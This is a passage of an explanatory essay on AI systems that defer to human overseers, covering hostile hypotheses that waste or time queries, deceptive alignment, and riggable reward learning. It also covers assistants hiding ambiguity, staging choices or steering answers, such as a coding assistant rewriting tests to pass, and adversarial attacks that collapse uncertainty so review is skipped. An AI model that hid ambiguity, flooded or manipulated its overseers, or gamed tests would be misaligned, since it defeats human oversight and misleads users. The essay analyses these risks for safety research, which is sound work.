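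The opposite tactic is to disagree often and use up queries. This fails quickly against a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, because the first answer refutes the hostile model. It works much better when the demonstrator's choices vary. Suppose a moderator removes half of a certain kind of borderline post, and a hostile model assigns removal a probability of 60 percent. The lowest probabilities across the true and hostile models are 0.5 for "remove" and 0.4 for "publish", which leaves a 0.1 chance that the learner asks. Each answer multiplies the hostile model's weight, relative to the true model's, by either 1.2 or 0.8, an average loss of about 2 percent. If the two models start with equal weight and α is 1/100,000, the hostile one lasts about 560 queries. While it lasts, it also raises the share of these posts that are removed from 50 to 55 percent.

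A subtler model can waste more queries. One that puts the figure at 51 percent triggers a query only once in a hundred posts, but it lasts for about 58,000 queries. For an overseer with a daily query budget, though, a model that triggers fewer queries in total but triggers them faster is the greater danger.

### Counting the queries

In the debate over *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a hard case in which a learner faces N decisions and has N models, only one of them correct. On one decision, which the learner can't identify in advance, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophe. On each of the others, a single wrong model differs from the rest, which are right. The learner sees one model disagree with all the others every time, so it has to ask all N times. If each model has the same weight w, N is 1/w. Cohen agreed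 that no method could do better in this case and said his own proven bound was worse. In the published paper, that bound grows roughly as 1/w⁴.

Vanessa Kosoy replied with a sketch of a method that needs far fewer queries, provided the designer can limit the weight of the hostile hypotheses. In her argument, ε and δ are limits on prior weights, not the tolerances they were in KWIK. ε is an upper limit on the combined prior weight of all the hostile hypotheses, and δ is a lower limit on the prior weight of the true one. The learner starts by discarding every hypothesis with a weight below δ. For simplicity, she assumes that the only possible answers are 0 and 1 and that each hypothesis always gives a definite prediction.

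At each step, let p₀ be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and p₁ the total for those that predict 1.

- If p₀ is more than ε above p₁, or if p₁ is zero, the learner answers 0.
- If p₁ is more than ε above p₀, or if p₀ is zero, it answers 1.
- Otherwise it asks.

The hostile hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε, so when one side leads by more than ε, the learner gives the same answer it would have given without them. When one side has no weight, all the surviving hypotheses agree, including the true one.

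The learner asks only when the weights of the two sides are within ε of each other. While the total surviving weight is much larger than ε, each side therefore has about half of it, and the answer eliminates one side. The weight falls to around ε after about log₂(1/ε) queries. Only about ε/δ hypotheses can then be left, because each weighs at least δ, and each further query eliminates at least one. The total number of queries is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

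Suppose the hostile hypotheses weigh 2⁻⁴⁰ in total and the true one weighs 2⁻⁵⁰. The first part of the query count is 40 and the second is 2⁻⁴⁰/2⁻⁵⁰ = 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for a total of about a thousand. A learner that knew no limit on the hostile weight, and so asked at every disagreement, might need about 10¹⁵ queries, because up to 2⁵⁰ hypotheses could weigh as much as the true one.

Kosoy listed among her assumptions that any predictor built only from non-hostile hypotheses is safe, though she had pointed out in another comment that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless hypothesis. She also assumed that asking is never less safe than acting, which she said was open to question. Christiano worried that many systems might stop and wait for humans at the same moment. He accepted the query count for humans who answer consistently, but expected it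 to rise to about ε²/δ² for humans whose answers vary, since hostile models could then deviate by small amounts. In the example, that would be about a million queries.

### The dispute over the ratio

The count is only useful if ε/δ is fairly small, and Christiano thought there was a significant probability that it is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. In this kind of theory, a hypothesis is a program, and each extra bit of length typically halves its prior weight. Christiano argued that if a good model of a human takes a trillion bits, it would not be surprising if the intended model needed 100 bits more than an effective hostile one, which would make the ratio 2¹⁰⁰. An overseer answering one query per second would need about 4 × 10²² years to answer 2¹⁰⁰ queries.

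Cohen thought the honest model was probably shorter. A hostile model has to predict what the human would do and also compute when to deviate, so the part that makes the honest prediction should be shorter by itself. Christiano answered that a part isn't always shorter than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. A program that derives a model of a human by reasoning could therefore be shorter than the model written out in full.

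Cohen also replied that the ratio measures weight, while the number of queries depends on how many separate times hostile models deviate. One query stops a hostile model even if it has a thousand times the weight of the true one, and can also stop a thousand hostile models if they all deviate at the same moment. Christiano pointed out that if the hostile program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there is room for about 2¹⁰⁰ versions of it, since adding meaningless bits makes new ones. Cohen accepted this. The number of queries then depends on whether the versions would deviate together or at different times.

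If 1,024 hostile models all choose from the same 100 best moments to deviate, they can cause at most 100 queries. If each picks at random from a million moments, they cause nearly 1,024. Cohen expected them to bunch together, because some moments offer much more influence than others. Spreading out would wear down the overseer, but a model that deviates early loses its weight, so only the others benefit. Christiano objected that a crowded moment is a bad time to deviate because a query is almost certain, so a competent model would choose a quieter one. Cohen answered that quiet moments are no safer, because the deviation itself triggers the query. Hubinger suspected that the models would find a way to coordinate anyway.

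Cohen's answer works as long as somebody answers every query, which an overseer with a limited query budget can't guarantee. If the budget is 500 queries and the models deviate at 1,024 separate times, the later deviations get through unless the learner does nothing while it waits. Cohen described a hostile model that holds out in case the operators quietly raise α after too many queries. So the bunching argument matters most for overseers who might run out of queries. The argument is still informal, and Cohen conceded that it might be hard to turn into a theorem without assuming the conclusion.

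### When the true model is missing

All these results share KWIK's assumption that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues call this realizability, also known as the "grain of truth" assumption. In the forum post, Cohen notes that the imitator can at least be bigger than the human it models, so it doesn't have to fit a model of the whole world, including itself, inside its own memory. But in the paper, Cohen and colleagues concede that there will always be some mismatch between a computer model and a real demonstrator, and that the assumption is unrealistic in many settings.

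Without the true model, the learner loses its guaranteed veto. A good honest approximation could still veto a catastrophe, but the learner may drop it first. Suppose the best honest model predicts that the moderator removes 60 percent of the borderline posts, when the real figure is 50. A hostile model has the figure exactly right but will deviate later. This reverses the roles in the earlier example. The honest model loses about 2 percent of its relative weight with each query and drops out after about 560 queries. The overseer's correct answers have then removed the only model that would have vetoed the catastrophe. Cohen's point about length applies here too, since a set that contains such an accurate hostile model might well contain its honest part as a separate model, but this isn't guaranteed.

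Under Kosoy's rule, as under KWIK, the learner makes no query when its surviving hypotheses agree on a wrong answer. Her rule also breaks down if the answers refute every hypothesis, because 0 and 1 then both have zero weight and the rule requires the learner to answer both. A practical version would need at least to stop and call for help when no hypothesis fits.

Starting with a long run of demonstrations helps when the true model begins with very little weight. If each demonstration rules out models holding half the remaining weight, the true model's weight doubles each time, and 40 demonstrations raise it from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰. This higher weight permits a larger α and tighter bounds. But demonstrations can't remove a hostile model that agrees with all of them, or add a true model that was missing from the start.

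### How likely hostile hypotheses are

Cohen has since argued that the danger is small for systems that only imitate humans. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction. Two of the six describe ways a hostile hypothesis might arise.

In 2016, Christiano gave an argument for how a learner could come to trust a hostile hypothesis, which he considers possibly right but not certain. A good predictor has to consider many complicated explanations of its data. One is that intelligent beings in some other world are broadcasting the data, in case a predictor somewhere is simulating them. These beings would copy human behaviour until the predictor trusted them, then broadcast a well-timed "mistake" that serves their own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would first have to pick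 our world out of all the worlds worth influencing. A hypothesis that specified our world directly, without the beings, would be simpler, so the learner should give it more weight.

If they are right, ε/δ may well be small. If the ratio is at most 1 and the true hypothesis has weight 2⁻⁵⁰, only the logarithmic part of Kosoy's count matters, and the learner needs about 50 queries. But a simpler rival does not have to be the true hypothesis, and many hostile hypotheses can together outweigh one honest one. The argument makes a huge ratio less plausible but does not give a numerical estimate.

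The other argument, from Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 work on deceptive alignment, is that a trained network might contain a goal-seeking part that behaves well during training, so that training doesn't change it, and pursues its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part has no reason to believe the world continues after the next training update. They also argue that it would do nothing useful during training except approve the output of the part that imitates humans, so training would tend to replace it with something that always approves. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and that it depends on how the designer builds the network.

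Their conclusion covers only pure imitators, and they consider reinforcement learners, which learn to maximize a reward, much more dangerous. The conclusion therefore leaves out most of the systems people use. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all the leading language models as reinforcement learners that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model.

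An ordinary neural network can't use the query rules directly, even if it is a pure imitator. The rules depend on differences between hypotheses, and Christiano noted that training is more like a search for the one hypothesis with the most weight. He estimated that running enough hypotheses for Kosoy's rule could multiply the computation needed by ε/δ, which is a thousandfold in the example. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and asking a human when their outputs differ. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment by Menda and colleagues in which an imitator that deferred in this way proved more robust, although its environment could restart after a failure. Hubinger was doubtful because networks from the same training process tend to behave alike. If they had all learned the same hostile behaviour, they would deviate together and never trigger a query.

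## When the system has a stake in the answer

A hostile hypothesis is one part of a learner that may otherwise ask honestly, but sometimes the whole system does better under one answer than another. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant by rewarding it whenever a program passes its tests, and a user tells it to "make the tests pass". This could mean that the assistant is allowed to rewrite the tests, which takes seconds, or that it must find and fix the fault in the program, which is harder. The assistant should ask which the user means, but the reward becomes harder to earn if the user wants the program fixed.

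The assistant could rewrite the tests without asking, which is hidden ambiguity. It could also ask in a way that makes the user more likely to choose C, or reopen the question after the user has settled it, which is false ambiguity. Mathematical analysis can show when these tactics would earn more reward for a system that is good at maximizing it, but experiments are needed to show whether trained models use them.

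### When hiding pays

Let a be the probability that asking brings an unwelcome answer, and let G be what that answer costs the system. If the system hides the ambiguity instead, somebody catches it with probability q, and it then pays a penalty L. Asking costs aG on average and hiding costs qL, so hiding pays when

aG > qL.

With a = 0.5, G = 10 and L = 100, the system loses 5 on average by asking and 100q by hiding, where q is the chance of detection. It therefore does better by hiding if q is below 5 percent.

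That may be hard to achieve. Somebody has to audit a case that the system decided alone and notice that a second reading was plausible. If reviewers notice this half the time, they must audit more than 10 percent of such cases. The moderators in the earlier example could review 200 of the platform's 10,000 daily posts. Even if they did only audits and answered no queries, they would check 2 percent of the posts and detect 1 percent of the hidden ambiguities, so the penalty would have to exceed 500. Flooding also makes hiding safer, because moderators who are busy with queries do fewer audits.

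A capable assistant may also be able to predict the answers. Suppose half the users would say C and half D, and the assistant can tell them apart. It asks the users who would say C and hides the question from the rest, for whom a = 1. Hiding the question is now in the assistant's interest unless the chance of detection exceeds 10 percent. A detection rate of 6 percent would therefore deter an assistant that can't predict the answers but not one that can. The assistant that can predict them would also have a reassuring record, since it often asks and its users nearly always approve.

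Overseers could raise the penalty instead of the detection rate, but a heavy penalty also falls on honest mistakes. A system that can't tell which cases reviewers will later call ambiguous would then ask about every doubtful one and use up the query budget.

The inequality assumes that the system loses something when the user says D. A system that aimed only to do what the user meant would lose nothing. D would tell it which work to do, and an answer that took no time or effort to get could never lower its expected success. G would be zero, and the system would not benefit from hiding at any detection rate. The incentive to hide therefore depends on how the system's objective responds to the overseer's answers.

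### How sincere answers can shift a belief

Suppose the assistant gives reading C a probability of 0.4 and reading D a probability of 0.6, and the user will answer truthfully. The user answers "C" with probability 0.4, which raises the assistant's belief in C to 1, and "D" with probability 0.6, which lowers it to 0. The assistant's expected belief in C after the answer is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, the same as before.

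This also holds for an unreliable user, provided the assistant knows how unreliable the user is. Suppose the user answers "C" 90 percent of the time when C is right and 20 percent of the time when it is wrong. The answer is "C" with probability 0.48, which raises the assistant's belief to 0.75, and "D" with probability 0.52, which lowers it to about 0.08. The probability-weighted average is again 0.4. An assistant that updates correctly can't choose a question that it expects, on average, to move its belief in a particular direction.

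Now suppose the assistant chooses which examples to show with the question. It picks three real but outdated tests that anyone would want to rewrite, and the chance that the user, answering sincerely, says "C" rises to 0.7. If the assistant's learning rule ignores this effect and still treats the answer as conclusive, the expected belief in C becomes 0.7.

A better learning rule would cancel the gain. The chance of "C" could reach 0.7 if the user says "C" whenever C is right and half the time when D is right, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. A learner that accounted for this would raise its belief in C only to 0.4/0.7, or about 57 percent, on hearing "C". The expected belief would then be 0.7 × (0.4/0.7) = 0.4, its starting value.

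How much the choice of examples sways real people is an empirical question, but the incentive to steer them can be calculated. Suppose the assistant gets 10 points if it ends up believing C and 1 point if it ends up believing D. Without steering, it has a 40% chance of ending up believing C, so its expected score is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 points. With steering, its expected score is 7.3. It would therefore gain from steering if doing so lost it fewer than 2.7 points.

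The same flaw can make it worthwhile for the assistant to reopen a settled question. Suppose the project's written rules forbid rewriting tests, so the correct probability of C is 0 and no truthful answer can raise it. If a hurried user still says "C" one time in ten, and the latest answer overrides the written rules, each query gives the assistant a 10 percent chance of permission, and seven independent queries give it a 52 percent chance of getting permission at least once.

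### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. The goal is a reward function R, which scores each complete history h of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process is a rule that gives the probability of each reward function after each history, P(R | h).

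The process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, μ, that the agent's actions can't change. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all possible environments. The agent's questions can then reveal the goal but can't alter it.

A process is riggable if the agent can change the expected reward function by choosing a different policy, as the assistant did when it moved the expected belief from 0.4 to 0.7. Otherwise, it is unriggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes still allow manipulation.

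Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. In their simulation, an agent on a small grid can step north to collect money, worth 10 points to a banker, or south to collect a stethoscope, worth 1 point to a doctor. The father stands one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east. Each step loses the agent 0.1 points. The answer from the first parent it asks fixes its reward function, and until then it gives each career half the weight. The researchers treat the mother's answer as correct.

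| What the agent expects to hear | Type of learning | What it learns to do | Reward by its own count | Reward by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Any combination, all equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 |
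| The same answer from both, either one equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent already knows that the mother will say "banker", but her answer counts only after the agent asks. It therefore walks to her and back instead of going straight to the money, which would have earned 9.9. It avoids the father because his answer would have made it a doctor.

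The second row is a case of hiding. The agent correctly predicts that either parent would say "doctor", so it asks neither and keeps counting the money as half right. Asking the father would have left it with 0.7 points by its own count instead of 4.9. In the hiding inequality, a = 1 and G = 4.2, and the simulation has no penalty for staying silent.

An agent in a riggable process may even choose an action that is worse under every goal it might have. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be right. The agent still asks her, because being a banker with the penalty is worth 9 and being a doctor without it is worth 1. They prove that every riggable process leads to such a choice after some relabelling of its reward functions, and that no unriggable process does.

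An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. In a chess example, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays White or Black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can press a switch so that it is rewarded if the opposing side wins instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a White win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent presses the switch. An overseer who checked only that the average belief about the reward stayed constant would miss this.

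Armstrong and colleagues propose using counterfactuals to make any process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if it is instead told to maximize the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched it on. For the coding assistant, the target could be the answer that the user would have given after seeing a random sample of tests. The assistant would then learn nothing useful by picking outdated tests, but somebody would have to estimate what the user would have said.

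The fix works best when the designers can specify everything in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if humans can modify it while it runs. A system that asks about unclear cases invites such modification, so it can steer its own goal through the same channel the overseer uses to control it.

### Withholding information for the human's benefit

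A system can hide something or stage a choice even when its goal doesn't conflict with the user's. Researchers study this with assistance games, models in which a human and an AI assistant share a reward function but only the human knows what it is. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) define observation interference as an action that gives the human less information than another available action with the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward.

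They prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere. For example, an assistant is installing software on a machine where someone has switched off the error log. The installation works half the time. Running an experiment gains the user 1 if the installation worked and loses her 2 if it failed. Without the log, the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so she doesn't run it. The best assistant switches the log back on, which raises her expected gain from 0 to 0.5 because she now runs the experiment only after a success.

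When the assistant knows something the human doesn't, interference can be the best choice. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, and it can only remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so that any version she picks will work. Each removal counts as interference because the full list contains more information. But if she knows the assistant's policy, she can learn which versions are compatible from the shorter list, which she couldn't do from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal solution without interference when interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy in this way.

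The assistant also has no need to remove entries if it can tell the user everything it knows without any downside. For overseers with a query budget, there usually is a downside, because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

Another of their examples resembles false ambiguity. A user is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about the processor's brand. Both machines use ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only which brand she likes. The assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, watches which she picks, and uses that preference when it later schedules jobs for her, so the fake choice helps her. If she always picks the machine she likes best, the assistant may need this trick even when it can send her any message, unless she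 can also tell it her preferences directly.

Human error gives a further reason to withhold details. In one example, a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0 points, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of human error in which people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. After reading the manual, the user averages about 3.86 points, because she often chooses wrongly when only 1 point is at stake. With only the summary, she compares an expected 4 points with 0, and her average rises to about 3.93.

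They also simulated a game in which a person picks one of five products and the assistant can hide some of them. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the payoff. The more private information it had, the more products it was best to hide. When the simulated person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which left the person in formal control but meant that the assistant made the choice.

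Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs, though less certain ones. A user who doesn't know that the assistant stages choices lacks this protection. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose any interference and let users override it.

A related model examines whether the assistant should ask at all. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let an assistant act immediately, wait for the human's decision, or shut itself down. In one example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows whether its deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and the two share these payoffs if the code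 runs:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. Her best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The optimal assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from a question that the code is modern, and the average payoff rises to 7/4. Legacy code fails on version 2.0, so the assistant is deciding a truly ambiguous case alone, but it does so for her benefit.

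Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other side knows, that side can make all the decisions. When neither side does, the best assistant may ask less often if the human has more information or if the assistant has less. In one of their constructions, letting the assistant send one additional message changes it from always asking to almost never asking. A drop in queries is therefore weak evidence that a system has started hiding ambiguity.

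These results assume a rational human, a single round, free questions and fully shared payoffs. The last assumption matters most for an overseer. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about, so an assistant that acts alone to maximize that function may do harm. The coding assistant rewarded for passing tests is in that position. An overseer who saw only that the coding assistant had stopped asking questions could not tell it apart from the helpful file deleter.

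### The wrong questions without any deceit

Even a sincere learner can arrive at a wrong concept through the questions it asks, like the tank classifier that showed its overseer blank grey fields. That example comes from *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. In this version of the tank story, the sunny photographs show tanks and the cloudy ones show the same scene without them.

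Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, with every tank photograph above 0.8 and every other photograph below 0.3. To find a cutoff between these values, the learner repeatedly shows the user a blank field whose brightness is the midpoint of the remaining range, starting at 0.55. The user truthfully says "not a tank" every time. After ten questions, the learner has narrowed the range from 0.5 to about 0.0005, just below 0.8. It will still call a sunny picture of an empty field a tank.

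The same ten answers could have corrected the mistake if the learner had kept "contains a tank" as a second plausible concept. That concept predicts "not a tank" for every blank field. If the cutoff is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range, the brightness concept predicts each answer with a probability of one half. If the two concepts started equally plausible, the ten answers would put the odds at 1,024 (2¹⁰) to 1 in favour of the tank concept. A photograph of a tank in the shade would have distinguished the two concepts with one question.

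Arbital therefore distinguishes finding the exact boundary of one concept from noticing that several concepts fit the data. It suggests generating random examples of the learned concept and testing whether a program can tell them from the real positive examples. Blank bright fields would fail that test at once. It also suggests preventing the system from relearning the first concept and seeing whether it can find a different one that fits.

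One commenter on the page argues that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict how a person would label a new picture, so the problem is motivation, not the ability to generalize. If so, more capable systems should waste fewer questions on blank fields. But the coding assistant needed the same ability to predict the user's answers in order to hide only the questions it expected to go badly.

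### A predictor with no stake

One way to address the incentive problem is to build a system that gains nothing from any particular answer. Researchers at LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organization, and elsewhere propose such a design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026). Their predictor estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed set of data. They call it disinterested because its training gives it no stake in what its predictions bring about.

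They call the training "consequence-invariant", meaning that the developers never reward, rank or select a predictor for the effects of its answers. The predictor may forecast that people will do one thing if it outputs 0.4 and another if it outputs 0.9, but nothing in its training favours the number with the more convenient result. It also can't earn reward by influencing the data that people collect later, because the current training run uses only the fixed dataset. Separate code, which people can inspect, controls how the predictions are used and blocks outputs when the predicted risk of harm is too high.

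If the coding assistant used such a predictor to judge its instructions, the predictor would have no incentive to report anything other than 0.4 for reading C. The predictor would lose nothing from the unwelcome answer, so G would be zero.

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most C × R. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training has favoured some over others, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because a harmful plan needs many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training has no signal that points towards harm.

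The argument about R doesn't fit hidden ambiguity well. Bengio and colleagues limit their result to harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones, and exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes. But one wrong score can cause a content filter to publish an illegal advertisement. Similarly, a predictor could stop the coding assistant from asking just by being slightly overconfident about reading C.

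Another problem is that a prediction can influence its own outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives the example of a forecast of high inflation that causes inflation by making people buy goods early. Forecasters often work under a proper scoring rule, which gives an honest forecast the best expected score when the forecast can't affect the outcome. Chan shows that when the forecast can affect the outcome, such a rule may reward the forecaster for manipulating the world, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this.

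Suppose a predictor states the probability p that a user will choose reading C, and the user, after seeing the prediction, chooses C with probability 0.2 + 0.6p. The only prediction that matches the resulting probability is 0.5. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls such a prediction a fixed point. Under squared-error scoring, a proper rule, its expected penalty is 0.25. If the predictor says 1 instead, the user chooses C with probability 0.8 and the expected penalty falls to 0.20. The predictor therefore gets a better score for an inaccurate prediction that pushes the user towards C.

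Consequence-invariant training removes this incentive as long as nobody scores the predictor on outcomes it has influenced. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that the problem could return even then, because a model might learn to search through possible predictions and pick the one with the best expected score. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a model would be dangerous only if it produced a coordinated pattern of errors, and that such patterns are rare. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, and that their design only partly solves this problem.

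*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a direct test. Researchers tell a model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be, and check whether it favours simple experiments. They then repeat the test but tell the model that they will ignore its answer. A preference for easily predicted outcomes that appears only when the prediction has influence is a warning sign of steering. A difference between the answers isn't proof on its own, because an honest forecast should also change if people plan to follow it.

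For a system that asks questions, the greatest gap is outside the predictor. In the proposed design, the surrounding code decides which cases to send to the overseer and which examples to show, but Bengio and colleagues' safety proof doesn't cover agents built around the predictor. They also exclude adversarial queries and assume that nobody has engineered the data to push the predictor towards harm. If the surrounding code picks the questions that users approve most often, the system again has a stake in the answer, even if the predictor is honest.

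The design also allows the overseer's answers to enter the dataset for the next training run. If the surrounding code chose examples that raised the chance of the answer "C" from 0.4 to 0.7, the next predictor could absorb that bias without any motive to do so. As a partial safeguard, the design records most text as a claim somebody made, not as a fact. The dataset would record that the user answered "C", and the predictor would have to infer whether C was true. To recover the original 0.4, it would also need data on which examples the user saw and how the system chose them.

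## Experiments with inputs built to trigger or prevent a question

An outsider with no access to a system's objective or surrounding code can still influence the data it receives. The attacker chose whole cases in the theorems on forced queries, but in the experiments below the attacker changes individual pixels or plants a few examples in the training data. Researchers then measure how much this changes which cases the system decides without asking a human.

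Most of the experiments attack image classifiers with the same basic technique. The attacker works out how each pixel affects some output of the classifier, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that changes the output as intended, and repeats this many times. No pixel may end up more than a fixed amount ε from its original value. A common limit is 8/255, or eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale, which a viewer would be unlikely to notice.

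### Raising and lowering uncertainty

Researchers at first studied uncertainty as a defence. If an altered image leaves the classifier unsure, the system can reject it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes one such defence, which caught 96 percent of the altered images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and wrongly rejected 1 percent of the ordinary ones. A later attack lowered the uncertainty while changing the answer. It got past the defence 98 percent of the time, but needed unusually large changes to the images.

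Ledda and colleagues study an attacker who wants a system to give a wrong uncertainty estimate, rather than a wrong answer, to mislead the person or program that relies on the estimate. An *under-confidence attack* raises the uncertainty. In their example, a doctor spends extra time on tumour images that a classifier marks as uncertain, and would waste that time if an attack made the classifier mark every image. An *over-confidence attack* lowers the uncertainty. Police officers watching a crowd through a counting tool might then trust a count that is far too low because of bad lighting.

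An under-confidence attack on a clear case creates false ambiguity, and many such attacks together amount to flooding. An over-confidence attack on an unclear case hides its ambiguity. In both, the attacker looks for a change δ to image x, no larger than ε, that minimizes γ · U(x + δ). Here U is the classifier's uncertainty about an image, and γ is 1 for over-confidence and −1 for under-confidence.

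*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attack on uncertainty alone. In 2021, Galil and El-Yaniv showed how to disrupt a classifier's confidence without changing its answers, so that a user wouldn't notice. Their attacker lowered the confidence of right answers and raised that of wrong ones, which required knowing which answers were right. The 2023 attacks don't require this knowledge.

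The 2023 experiments tested only the over-confidence attack. Several of the attacked systems measured uncertainty by how much a set of answers disagreed. A deep ensemble compares the answers of five networks trained from different random starting points. Dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off. The most effective attack on both pushed all the answers towards the class that was already most likely.

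Suppose five networks in a content filter give a post probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8 for "remove". Their average is 0.6 and their variance is 0.068, so the filter asks the overseer. After the attack, they give 0.97, 0.96, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.97. "Remove" is still the filter's choice, but the variance is now 0.00004, so the filter no longer asks.

The attack cut the ensemble's variance to around 10⁻⁶, compared with around 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout, without reducing the classifiers' accuracy. Ledda and colleagues were surprised to find that ensembles were the least robust method they tested. This counts against Kosoy's suggestion of asking a human whenever such networks disagree. Training the networks from different starting points may help against accidental errors, but an attacker who can compute the effect of each pixel on all five networks can make them agree. The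 researchers expect that a larger ensemble would be harder to attack but would require more computation.

They also mixed 600 images from the familiar classes with 900 from classes the networks had never learned. Without an attack, the unfamiliar images had higher uncertainty, so a system that rejected the most uncertain images would reject those first. Large enough changes to the unfamiliar images reversed this order. A system that could refer only a fixed number of images to a human overseer would then have referred images the classifier could handle and decided the unfamiliar ones alone.

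A similar problem affects automated gatekeepers that allow or block the actions of AI agents. In *One Word Opens the Gate*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) found that decisions reversed by an attack had no lower confidence than the originals, so sending the lowest-confidence decisions to review did not help.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training, the usual defence against altered images, was designed to prevent wrong answers. Developers repeatedly attack the classifier during training and teach it the right answers for the altered images. In 2024, Ledda and colleagues tested whether this training also protects uncertainty estimates, this time using both attacks.

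They had theoretical reasons to expect some protection. A classifier with two classes is most uncertain on the boundary between them, and adversarial training makes it harder to push an image to the boundary. Adversarial training also makes a classifier less confident to begin with, so an over-confidence attack has further to go. Suppose the true probability of a class is z and an attacker can shift the classifier's probability by up to β. In their simplified model, ordinary training leads the classifier to state z, while adversarial training leads it to state

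α = z − β(2z − 1).

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the classifier trained against attacks outputs a confidence of 0.74. If the system asks the overseer whenever confidence is below 0.8, it asks about this case, which it would have decided alone after ordinary training. The defence therefore uses some of the query budget even when nobody attacks, unless the owner also lowers the threshold.

The experiments covered 23 classifiers that other researchers had already trained against attacks, 15 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For each image, Ledda and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest uncertainty they could produce. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 when the classifier is certain and about 2.3 when it gives all ten CIFAR-10 classes the same probability. The average gap ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 across the CIFAR-10 classifiers,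 excluding one whose design may have defeated the attack method without making the classifier robust. An attacker could therefore still move the uncertainty by 15 to 40 percent of the scale. For ImageNet's thousand classes, the average gap ranged from 1.35 to 2.27 on a scale of about 6.9.

The CIFAR-10 classifier with the smallest reliable gap was also one of the least certain. It was right about 86 percent of the time, but its average confidence was 39 percentage points lower than its accuracy. An attacker can't make this classifier much less certain, because it is already uncertain about nearly every input, but a system that used its confidence scores without adjusting them would send its overseer too many questions.

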